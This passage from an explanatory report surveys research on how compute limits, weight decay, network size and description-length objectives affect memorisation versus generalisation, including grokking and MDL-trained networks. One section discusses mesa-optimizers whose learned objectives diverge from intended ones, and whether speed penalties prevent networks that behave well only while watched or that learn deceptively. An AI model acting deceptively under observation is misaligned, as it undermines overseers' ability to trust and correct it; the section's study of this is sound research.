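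The experimenters trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the row 64 steps ahead. Some models predicted that row directly. Others, which the experimenters call looped models, also wrote out intermediate rows. A model with 16 loops wrote down every fourth row and could use each one to work out the next. The extra rows added to both the computing time and the length of the description counted for these models. The time budget covered training as well as prediction.

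With small budgets, the direct predictors gave the shorter total description. As the budget grew, their predictions improved and their epiplexity rose, which Finzi and colleagues attribute to the networks learning to recognise more kinds of glider and more of their collisions. Past a certain budget, the 16-loop model suddenly did better. Both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because that model had learned to simulate the automaton a few steps at a time. Models with two, four or eight loops never beat direct prediction, perhaps because each loop still had to cover too many steps to make the task much simpler.

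In this experiment, tighter limits on computing time went with a longer and more elaborate solution, and relaxing them allowed a short one. If the interpretation is right, the short solution should also be more general, because repeating a local rule works for any number of steps, while knowledge of collisions over 64 steps may not apply to other run lengths. But prediction losses and estimated description lengths are only indirect evidence of what the networks learned, and the experiment didn't test longer runs.

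Finzi and colleagues caution that brute-force solutions like this one are seldom feasible. With natural data and realistic computing budgets, they expect more computing to reveal more structure and so raise epiplexity. In principle, someone could predict a photograph or a conversation by simulating the physics behind it, but no physical computer could run the simulation. Rule 54 is an exception because its underlying rule needs little enough computation for a small network to run it.

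They also argue that a longer program can be an advantage because a model may be able to reuse parts of it on other tasks. To test this, they trained networks on chess games written with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity and made prediction harder, because the network had to work out how the game could have led there. After further training on new tasks, the networks trained with the position first did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

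This is some evidence that richer structure transfers. However, the experiment changed the order of the data, not the time limit, and only one of the two new tasks showed a benefit. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has acquired, not whether that structure is relevant to any particular task.

### When a network learns to search

AI safety researchers Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reached the same trade-off in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by asking when training would produce a network that itself runs a search. Such a network, which they call a mesa-optimizer, looks through possible actions or plans for those that score well on some internal objective. They worry that this objective could match the intended one during training but diverge from it in new situations, where the network would still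 competently pursue the wrong objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" expects training to produce learned search partly because search copes well with variety. In its toy model, training has a fixed amount of optimisation, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. For example, if training has 1,000 bits and N situations each need a completely different policy, tuning a separate policy for each gives 1,000/N bits per situation. Training could instead use 400 bits to build a search procedure that contributes 10 bits in any situation, and divide the other 600 among the situations.

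With 10 situations, separate tuning is better because it gives each situation 100 bits, compared with 70 for search. Search is better with 100 situations, at 16 bits each compared with 10. With these made-up numbers, the two methods break even at 40 situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications. The most important one here is the assumption that no two situations share a policy.

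Their other reason is compression. Listing every turn in a long maze could take thousands of bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze might take fewer. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a general maze solver from that single maze. This extreme form of the argument for scarcity depends on the maze being long, because for a short maze the list of turns would be shorter than the program.

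They expect a limit on computing time to have the opposite effect. A network that searches has to do so each time it answers, so a limit on that time favors doing the work during training and storing the results as heuristics. They state this as a speculative conjecture about Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple logic gates. Under the conjecture, neither the circuit with the fewest gates for a problem nor the one with the fewest layers is ever a mesa-optimizer.

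They also call a time penalty a "double-edged sword". It may make learned search less likely, but if search arises anyway, the penalty may favour an objective that is quick to compute over the one the designers intended.

### Does training favour search?

Critics have since questioned whether the compression argument applies to real networks. They agree that the shortest program for a task is often some kind of search, but they argue that training doesn't look for the shortest program. It looks for parameters that make the best use of the fixed amount of arithmetic a standard network does for each output. Trying many candidates uses arithmetic that could have gone into better heuristics, and ordinary training has no strong preference for short descriptions that would make up for the loss. They allow for exceptions, such as mazes that change every time and have few regularities to exploit.

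An artificial game shows how strong such an exception can be. A player starts with a random string and adds either A or B to it ten times. After each move, a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string, and the player wins if the final string starts with a 1 bit. No known heuristic predicts the outcome, so a player who guesses wins about half the time. A player who can compute the hashes can almost always win by trying sequences of moves until one works. The critics reply that realistic tasks have more structure, but they haven't defined "realistic" precisely enough to settle the matter.

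The critics' assumption of a fixed budget also fits some systems better than others. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model which can save and recall intermediate results has more time to finish a computation, and they expect this to favour search. A language model that writes out its reasoning has that kind of memory. It uses a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word, so the total grows with the length of the answer.

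Finzi and colleagues report one experiment that bears on whether networks learn to search. They ran a different automaton, rule 30, for four steps and trained a network to predict the result with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The computing needed to reach the best possible loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as would be expected if the network tried every combination of hidden values and discarded those that didn't fit. In an appendix, however, they assume that the budgets were far too small to try every combination, so the experiment is only weak evidence of learned search.

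Researchers also disagree about whether the fastest solution to a task would be safe. Some hoped that a strict time penalty would rule out a network that behaves well only while it is being watched, because such a network has to spend extra time checking whether it is. The main counterargument involves a large and varied set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these examples". The fastest circuit for the whole set might be one that learns a model from the examples and then applies it. That circuit has no wasted steps, but the model it learns may still have some. If the quickest way of learning sometimes produces a deceptive model, the fastest circuit will sometimes behave deceptively.

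Sceptics answer that a circuit with the right policies built in could be faster still. Defenders reply that stored policies take up more room with every task added, whereas a learning procedure stays about the same size. The counterargument shows only that a guarantee of minimal computing time for a circuit needn't extend to whatever the circuit finds when it runs, without establishing that a suitable set of tasks exists or that fast learning produces deceptive models.

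### Two meanings of "general"

Achille and Soatto want to penalize computing time so that models will learn, while Hubinger and colleagues expect such a penalty to replace a flexible search with fixed heuristics. They largely agree that a system can work out each answer afresh when the penalty is small, but must do more of the work during training when it is large.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different definitions of generalising. For Hubinger and colleagues, search generalises because it can find a good action in a situation that never came up in training. Achille and Soatto consider solvers that all get the right answer eventually, so they ask only whether past experience makes new tasks quicker to solve. Trial search for modular division is therefore general in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even though it has learned nothing by Achille and Soatto's measure.

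Neither side thinks the best system would rely on blind search or stored answers alone. Achille and Soatto's ideal solver still searches, but it first tries what experience suggests is likely to work. Hubinger and colleagues cite the strongest chess and Go programs as examples of search, and these programs use learned heuristics to decide which moves to examine.

The two theories make different assumptions about what tasks have in common. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, every situation needs its own policy, so a system must either tune each policy separately or search. This excludes procedures like Euclid's algorithm, which computes inverses quickly for every modulus. Achille and Soatto assume that tasks share procedures that a system can learn once and reuse. But their formula gives only the number of bits that a solver must learn, and a list of inverses can supply those bits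 as well as an algorithm can.

A time limit can therefore push a learner toward a general method only if the tasks share a fast one, the tasks are too varied for stored answers to take less computation, and the learner can find the method through training. Division with large and changing moduli meets the first two conditions. As far as anyone knows, the hash game has no fast general method, so a learner without time to search would have to guess.

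## Small networks trained on arithmetic

Researchers have also used modular arithmetic for their closest studies of how real networks move from memorising to something more general. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the division equations modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Within 1,000 training steps the network got nearly all the training equations right, but it still did no better than chance on the rest. Its test accuracy barely rose before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

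Training can keep changing a network that makes no mistakes, because it reduces a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to each correct answer. The loss keeps falling as those probabilities approach 1.

The length of the delay varies a lot. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on a fifth of the 9,409 addition problems modulo 97. One network got all its training problems right by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the rest at step 33,000. Three more with the same settings but different random starting weights took between 22,000 and 212,000 steps, and one more hadn't generalised after 400,000. The delay is also longer with less training data. On a task about combining permutations, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held only 25–30% of all examples, removing another 1% added 40–50% to the typical training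 time. With large training sets, training and test accuracy rise together.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition problems modulo 113, with weight decay, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The method they read out of its weights places the 113 numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds by turning. To add a and b, the network does the following:

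1. It looks up the position of each number on the circle, as cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle.
2. It combines the two positions with the identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct sum modulo 113.
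4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies and picks the c with the highest total.

Sums wrap around without any extra step, because a full turn ends where it began. A single frequency would leave little margin for error. At k = 1, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which put neighbouring numbers much further apart. If the five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

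Nanda and colleagues tested this interpretation by editing the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. Manir and Rupa later found similar structure in two fully connected networks, where five frequencies accounted for about 75% of the strength of the number representations, and in a transformer, where five accounted for 98.5%.

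Once they knew the final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network had relied on them at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised answers and did not use the frequencies. Its reliance on them then grew gradually until epoch 9,400, while its test performance stayed poor. Test performance improved suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account, in which weight decay first removes the remaining memorised answers and then refines the frequencies.

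The circle method works for every pair of numbers modulo 113, but it is less general than Euclid's algorithm. The network stores a position for each of the 113 symbols, much as the list of inverses in the division example stores one entry per number, and it would have to learn new positions for modulus 127. It also scores every possible answer, so with a hundred-digit modulus it would be as impractical as trial search. The test is also mild, because it holds back only some combinations of numbers, and every number still appears in training.

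### Why the memorised answers fade

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by what each solution costs. A circuit, in their usage, is any mechanism inside the network that produces answers, and a network can contain a memorising circuit and a general one at the same time. Training minimises this sum, where α sets the strength of weight decay:

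prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

Giving correct answers higher scores lowers the first term, but this usually takes larger weights, which raise the second. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. If two circuits both get every training example right, training can lower the sum by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues show this exchange on a simpler task in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (2023). Their network received thirty random binary digits and had to determine whether the first three contained an odd number of 1s. At first it used all thirty digits to tell the 1,200 training sequences apart. Weight decay then shrank the connections to the 27 irrelevant digits, and test accuracy rose sharply when the last of these connections disappeared. Just before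 that, the prediction loss on the training set rose slightly as the network traded a little accuracy in its predicted probabilities for smaller weights.

The delay occurs only if the general circuit is slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of two fixed answer tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training set. Training could adjust only how strongly each table counted. Grokking appeared when the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to learn. Test performance never improved when that table was less efficient than the other, and it improved at once when both were equally quick to learn.

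Each new training example makes memorising less efficient, because the network has one more answer to store. A general circuit already gets the new example right, so its efficiency stays the same. Varma and colleagues concluded that there must be a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient and above which the general circuit is. The division example had a similar crossover, since a 600-bit program becomes shorter than the stored answers at about 88 equations. The strength of weight decay shouldn't change the critical size, which depends only on the relative efficiency of the two circuits.

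They tested the claim about efficiency on networks that could only memorise, because their training labels were random, and on networks that relied almost entirely on the circle method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while the circle-method networks didn't. But the results varied widely with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than some of the circle-method networks.

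Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if it was trained further on a subset of the data below the critical size, because memorising so few examples takes smaller weights than the general solution. They tested this on a network that had learned addition modulo 113 from all 12,769 pairs. The network went back to memorising, even though it already answered every pair in the subset correctly. As the subset shrank across a narrow range of sizes, final test accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and the strength of weight decay made little difference to the curve. They called this ungrokking and found it on other tasks.

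They thought a network might also settle on a mixture of the two circuits near the critical size, although their theory didn't require it. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still cites both results as confirmed predictions of the theory.

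Ungrokking is the stronger evidence. If grokking only required more time to find the general method, a network that had already learned the method should not lose it. But cutting the training data under the same weight decay turned a general solution back into a memorised one, so scarcity of data can make a learned strategy less general.

### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete but don't think it is wrong. They suggest that something else also favours efficient circuits, perhaps gradient descent itself, the usual training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to lower the loss. The speed of the switch would then depend on the combined strength of both pressures. That fits the observation that grokking slows but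 doesn't disappear as weight decay weakens. However, the second pressure remains unidentified.

It also doesn't explain why the networks of Nanda and colleagues never grokked without weight decay or a similar constraint. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced such failures to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant, without changing its answers. The scores keep growing until the computer can no longer represent the differences between them. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about a ten-millionth to 1 leaves exactly 1. The probability of the correct answer then rounds to 1, the loss rounds to 0, and most of the signal that drives learning vanishes.

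Prieto and colleagues replaced the formula that turns scores into probabilities with one that avoids the rounding. Networks that had been stuck at chance then grokked without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially. This rules out the idea that networks generalise because their weights shrink. Manir and Rupa later found that five networks of the same width all generalised at about the same average weight size, but they trained all five with weight decay. Circuit efficiency fits Prieto and colleagues' result better, because it concerns the size of the scores a circuit produces relative to the size of its weights, and training can favour the more efficient circuit while both scores and weights grow. Still, weight decay now seems to have at least two effects, one of which is just to keep the scores small enough for learning to continue.

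In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues made memorising harder by giving each number a random 14-bit code instead of its own input line. With that change alone, training and test accuracy rose together, without weight decay. This is good evidence for the argument from scarcity, although the scarce resource was detail in the input, not the size of the network or its weights.

Grokking can also occur with penalties other than weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, while the sum of their squares rose. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives delayed generalisation in a mathematical model with no penalty. Adding a penalty to that model can change the delay or make the target accuracy unreachable.

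When weight decay is present, it seems to determine how quickly a network generalises. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 and found that the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. They argue that weight decay stops a network from fitting its training data exactly, and that the small remaining errors keep reshaping its internal features. But the timing can't confirm this explanation, because Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the same relationship for linear models, which don't learn new features. Pracher and colleagues agree that the timing alone can't distinguish the two cases.

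Experiments that change the learning rule give better evidence for the role of leftover weight. Weight decay normally removes weight that doesn't affect a network's answers on its training data, but some learning rules preserve it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained with such rules memorised modular addition and still scored near zero on the test after 15,000 epochs, while those trained in the usual way grokked. The amount of leftover weight separated the two outcomes in all nine configurations. This is a correlation, but it is one that the weight-decay account predicts.

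Smaller weights don't always mean a more general method. Pearce and colleagues found that one of their networks didn't generalise on modular addition even with weight decay. It did generalise when they wrote at least one of its two weight matrices as a product of two others and trained those factors instead. The circle method, which represents numbers as points on a circle, needs large weights in the combined matrices, so penalising those weights discourages it. The effect of weight decay therefore depends on how the weights are expressed, just as Solomonoff induction depends on the language used to measure program length. Weight size only roughly approximates description length, which some researchers have used as the training objective instead.

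### Too much weight decay

In *NeuralGrok*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on four arithmetic tasks modulo 97, using two strengths of weight decay. The transformers learned all four tasks at 0.001 but none at 0.01, where they failed even on the training examples.

Manir and Rupa tested seven strengths on a four-layer, fully connected network, with three runs each:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average delay after memorising |
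|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | memorised only |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 steps |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 steps |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | didn't memorise |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | didn't memorise |

Doubling the best setting was enough to stop the network from learning. In the failed runs, the network hadn't reached 99% accuracy on its training problems after 60,000 steps, while at the weaker settings it usually took a few thousand steps to get there.

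Manir and Rupa's transformer generalised in every run with weight decay from 0.1 to 5, a much wider range than the narrow one they describe. It was fastest at 5, the strongest setting they tried. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, did find an upper limit for transformers. The time to generalise fell from 1,090 epochs at 0.1 to 83 at 2, but at 10 the networks collapsed. Weight decay settings aren't comparable between studies, because their effect depends on the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). With a modified training method, a weight decay of 0.01, at which Zhou and colleagues' transformers had failed, sped up learning on addition.

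*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks generalised faster as weight decay rose from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.3 and above, their weights shrank almost to zero and test accuracy stayed at 1%, which is chance. Too much weight decay could in principle leave a network with a rule that is too simple, such as one that works only for small numbers, but that did not happen here, in the one case with detailed measurements.

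### "Too Big to Think"

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) limited the number of parameters rather than applying weight decay to a large network. They trained character-level transformers of four sizes on the 200 single-digit addition and subtraction problems, leaving out the four that combine 5 and 7. They separately trained the same designs on fifty statements of the form "Capital of X is Y", and then on both sets together. They tested each held-out problem ten times.

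| Parameters (arithmetic version) | Held-out problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, facts only | Held-out problems, both tasks | Capitals, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Only the smallest network solved the held-out problems, and it was the only one that couldn't store the capitals. Barron and White conclude that limited capacity forces a network to find the underlying rule, while larger networks memorise. They found the same pattern when they gave all the networks equal weight decay. Training the largest network for 1.5 million steps didn't help it solve the held-out problems.

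The evidence for the smallest network's success is weak. It comes from only four problems, and ten attempts at each don't amount to forty independent tests. All four are in the middle of an otherwise complete table, so a network could solve them by interpolating between neighbouring answers. The scores are also the best from about 120 checks during training, and those checks included the held-out problems. Picking the best score could inflate the smallest network's result, but it can't explain why the others scored zero, since they were checked as many times.

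Barron and White also tested the smallest network on problems with numbers up to 19. It got none of the additions right and 4.75% of the subtractions. The test was hard because the network's training had included no two-digit inputs, but they take the result as showing that it hadn't learned a general procedure for arithmetic. They call what it did "narrow extrapolation", and in this report's terms it had learned a heuristic for single digits.

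A lack of capacity may not explain why the network extrapolated. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, its 1,460 parameters could hold about 5,300 bits, roughly six times the space needed for the 196 training answers, which take at most about 830 bits. But by the same estimate, the version trained on capitals could hold about 6,900 bits. Spelling out fifty countries and their capitals takes perhaps 4,000, yet that version learned hardly any of them. Either very small networks hold much less per parameter, or training doesn't make full use of their capacity.

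The results for both tasks together also fit poorly with the idea that limited capacity produces rules. The middle-sized network, with about 5,000 parameters, was evidently short of capacity, since its score on the capitals fell from 100% to 88%, but it still got none of the held-out problems right. The smallest network did even worse on arithmetic, scoring under 40% overall, including problems it had trained on. Barron and White acknowledge that the shortage of capacity should have pushed the middle-sized network toward the rule but did not.

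Large networks don't always memorise, either. Power and colleagues trained a transformer with 400,000 parameters on division, and it filled in half of a table correctly. Verma reports grokking in networks of up to 85 million parameters. One important difference is that Barron and White used only 196 problems. Varma and colleagues point out that when a task has few possible inputs, even the complete set may fall below the critical size. Size clearly mattered in Barron and White's experiment, because the three smaller networks differed only in width and learned from the same problems, though the largest also had more layers and a learning rate a thousand times lower. But the grokking experiments suggest that many larger networks wouldn't memorise if they had thousands of problems to learn from.

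### What small arithmetic tasks can settle

Experiments like these are good for establishing causes because researchers can train hundreds of networks that differ in only one setting. The correct method is also known, so researchers can look for it in the weights instead of inferring it from test scores. These experiments show that constraining the weights can make a network switch from storing a table of answers to using a method that fills in the missing entries, and that constraining them somewhat more can stop the network from learning at all.

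Experiments on arithmetic can't show how common grokking is in other tasks. Varma and colleagues think the sharp switch depends on having only two kinds of solution, one that is learned quickly but needs large weights and one that is learned slowly but needs smaller weights. A language model needs many circuits, for things such as spelling, grammar and facts, and these probably differ widely in both respects. *Omnigrok* (2022) reported grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker than on arithmetic and required a slightly unusual training setup.

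A constraint helps only if training can find the general method. Power and colleagues never got their networks to generalise on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when they trained on 95% of all (x, y) pairs. Zhou and colleagues found that a transformer trained in the standard way with weight decay failed even to memorise its training examples on a task that combines five numbers modulo 7, but it learned the task when they fixed the size of each training update.

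These experiments also do not compare computing time. Each network does a fixed amount of arithmetic per answer, and the modulus stays the same throughout training and testing. A network that has learned the circle method gets a perfect score, and nothing in the task favours a method like Euclid's that also works for much larger numbers.

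## Networks trained to have the shortest description

Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla, Roni Katzir and their colleagues have trained networks to minimize description length itself, instead of relying on weight decay, and tested them on strings much longer than any in the training data. Their experiments therefore test the minimum description length (MDL) principle more directly than the work on grokking does.

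Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) searched for the network that minimises the MDL sum in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. This sum is the number of bits needed to encode the network plus the number needed to encode the training data given the network. The second term is the usual prediction loss, but the first requires a scheme for encoding networks as bits.

### Writing a network in bits

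Lan and colleagues used recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and can carry values from one step to the next. Their code for a network gives the number of units, then each unit's activation function (the rule that turns its input into its output), bias (a constant added to the input) and outgoing connections. For each connection, the code gives the unit it leads to, its weight, and whether it acts immediately or at the next step. Lan and colleagues set by hand the number of bits each activation function adds to the code. Passing the input on unchanged adds 0 bits, squaring it adds 2, and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 adds 8.

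Each weight is a fraction. The code for a whole number is a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves, so that a decoder can tell where the number ends. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits: 1 for the sign, 5 for the 2 and 7 for the 5.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. As fractions, these are 1/10 and 1,117/50,000, which take 13 and 57 bits to encode. An L2 penalty, which like weight decay depends on the squares of the weights, is about 20 times as large for 0.1 as for 0.02234. An L1 penalty, which depends on their absolute values, is also larger for 0.1. Neither penalty depends on the number of digits, so in principle a single tiny weight with enough digits could store a whole training set while adding almost nothing to either penalty.

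Gradient descent can't minimise the length of this code because the length doesn't change smoothly with the weights. For example, changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.501 has almost no effect on the network's answers but lengthens the weight's encoding from 9 bits to 41. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with random networks, repeatedly picks two of them, makes a randomly altered copy of the one with the shorter total description, and discards the other. An alteration can add or remove a unit or connection, change a numerator or denominator, or swap an activation function. Most runs lasted 25,000 generations and kept 125,000 networks in 250 groups, which occasionally exchanged members.

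### Counting a's and b's

One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of a's followed by equally many b's. Lan and colleagues trained on 100 or 500 strings, with up to 14 or 22 a's, so listing the strings would take far more bits than in Yang, Li and colleagues' two-string example. Lan and colleagues' search found a network that takes only 139 bits to describe.

The network's one hidden unit is a counter that rises by 1 at each a and falls by 1 at each b, because each a adds 2 and every letter subtracts 1. The output for b is on while the count is above zero, and the output for a is on until the first b arrives. The output for "end of string" is always about 0.0000003, which makes no practical difference until the b's catch up with the a's and the other two outputs are both zero. Because the network scales its outputs to add up to 1, the end of the string then gets all the probability.

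Because the network is so small, Lan and colleagues could prove that it works for strings of any length, with an error below one in a million in each probability. They also proved that the search had found correct networks for several other tasks, including adding binary numbers. The addition network was trained on pairs of numbers no larger than 20, and it correctly added all 62,500 pairs of larger test numbers, while the best of 84 standard setups got 79.4% right.

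The best standard network scored 99.8% on the a's and b's, but a network that always predicted another b, and so missed the end of every string, would score about the same. The score covers every predictable symbol, and the strings have up to about a thousand b's, so missing the end of each one barely lowers it.

The MDL networks didn't score perfectly on every task. On strings made of four equal-length blocks of letters, they scored 99.9% after training on 500 strings and 68.6% after training on 100. Lan and colleagues also reported the best of three runs, chosen by test performance. Choosing by training performance would have lowered one of the perfect scores to 97.6%.

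### Large weights with short descriptions

Standard training might fail on this task because gradient descent doesn't find the correct network, or because another network scores better on the training objective. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, investigated this with an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control how much of its memory it keeps at each step. They set its weights by hand so that it counts correctly for strings of any length.

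A gate multiplies the memory by a number between 0 and 1. Counting exactly requires a gate of 1, but the gate's formula only approaches 1 as its input grows. With an input of 5, the gate keeps 99.3% of the memory at each step, so about half the original value is lost after 100 steps. With an input of 127, the gate is so close to 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to 1.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir therefore built their network from weights of 127, the largest number with seven binary digits. A weight of 127 takes 19 bits to describe, while an arbitrary decimal such as 0.734 takes 39. But the L2 penalty on 127 is about 30,000 times higher than the penalty on 0.734, so penalizing weight size discourages the large weights that make the network's count reliable.

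They compared the hand-built network with the best of 3,360 LSTMs they trained in the ordinary way, with various combinations of L1 or L2 penalties, early stopping and dropout. Early stopping ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving, and dropout switches off random units during training. The table gives the lowest value of each objective they found around each network, using their weakest L1 and L2 penalties.

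| Objective (lower is better) | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Prediction loss + L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Prediction loss + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The trained network had seen at most 21 a's in training and was correct for up to 72. From 73 on, it accepted strings that were one b short. Early stopping accounted for some of its success. The best network trained without early stopping or a weight penalty had a slightly lower prediction loss than the hand-built one, but its test accuracy was only about 65% because it had fitted chance patterns in the training sample.

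The experimenters also varied the weights of the hand-built network along two random directions. With an L1 or L2 penalty, the objective was lowest at a different network, which made more mistakes. The MDL objective was lowest at the hand-built network.

These results are stronger evidence against L1 and L2 than for MDL. The two networks fit the training data about equally well, so even a much weaker penalty on weight size would favour the wrong network. But almost any random change to the hand-built weights turns simple numbers into long fractions, so MDL was unlikely to favour a network with slightly different weights. Gradient descent had also put no pressure on the trained network to have weights with short descriptions. Lan, Chemla and Katzir acknowledge that some other network might have a better MDL score and still count badly.

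In some network designs, small weights and short descriptions can also go together. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) analyses transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step. Such weights can't store information in extra digits, so the size penalty roughly measures the number of nonzero weights. Musat proves that if the shortest program for a function has length K, the smallest penalty with which a network can compute that function approaches K/log₂K, in suitable units, as K grows. However, the proof concerns the best possible network, which training might not find. These transformers also have no gates that need large weights to work exactly.

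### Six small languages

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six languages: equal runs of two letters, equal runs of three letters, balanced brackets of one kind, balanced brackets of two kinds, nested sums such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), and a toy English whose only noun is "dogs". They put a correct network into the genetic algorithm's starting population and ran the search under four objectives. Under a suitable objective, the search should keep the correct network or replace it with one at least as good. The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the theoretical optimum.

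| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty, size capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal runs | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Three equal runs | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL came closest to the optimum on all six. When Abudy and colleagues fixed the wiring and let the search change only weights and biases, the four objectives were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on the two equal-run languages. Most of MDL's advantage on those languages therefore came from keeping the network small. On toy English the advantage remained, and MDL was 0.8% above the optimum, compared with 12.7% for L1 and 39.3% for L2.

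They also tried gradient descent on three of the languages, starting from correct weights. The networks drifted away from the correct solution with L1, L2 or no penalty, and finished as much as 5% above the optimum. The experiments used only one penalty strength, so a weaker one might have done less damage.

### The nested brackets

With two kinds of bracket, counting isn't enough, because ([)] has the right number of each bracket in the wrong order. The network needs a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Lan and colleagues had designed one by hand in 2021 that stores everything in a single whole number. An opening bracket multiplies the number by 3 and then adds 1 if it is square or 2 if it is round, so "([" gives 2 and then 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the next bracket to close must be square. Closing it takes the number back to 2.

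Their search never found this network or an equally good one, even with twice the usual population. The best network it found had a total description length of 148,497 bits, compared with 147,804 for the hand-built one. The correct network therefore scored better under MDL, and the failure was in the search. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may be useful only once it is complete, so a search that makes one change at a time would get no reward for building part of one.

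The 2025 tests didn't overcome this failure, because Abudy and colleagues started the search from a correct network. The tests also produced a different kind of failure, in which the search replaced the correct 579-bit network with a flawed 327-bit one. The flawed network needed only 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings, so its total description was shorter, at about 2,457 bits against 2,701. This time the search was correctly minimizing the objective. Abudy and colleagues' claim that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations therefore holds only when there is enough data.

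Judging by the flawed network's errors, the correct network would make up for its longer description after very roughly 5,000 to 15,000 strings. That fits the 2021 result, where the hand-built stack had the better score with a training set of 20,000 strings.

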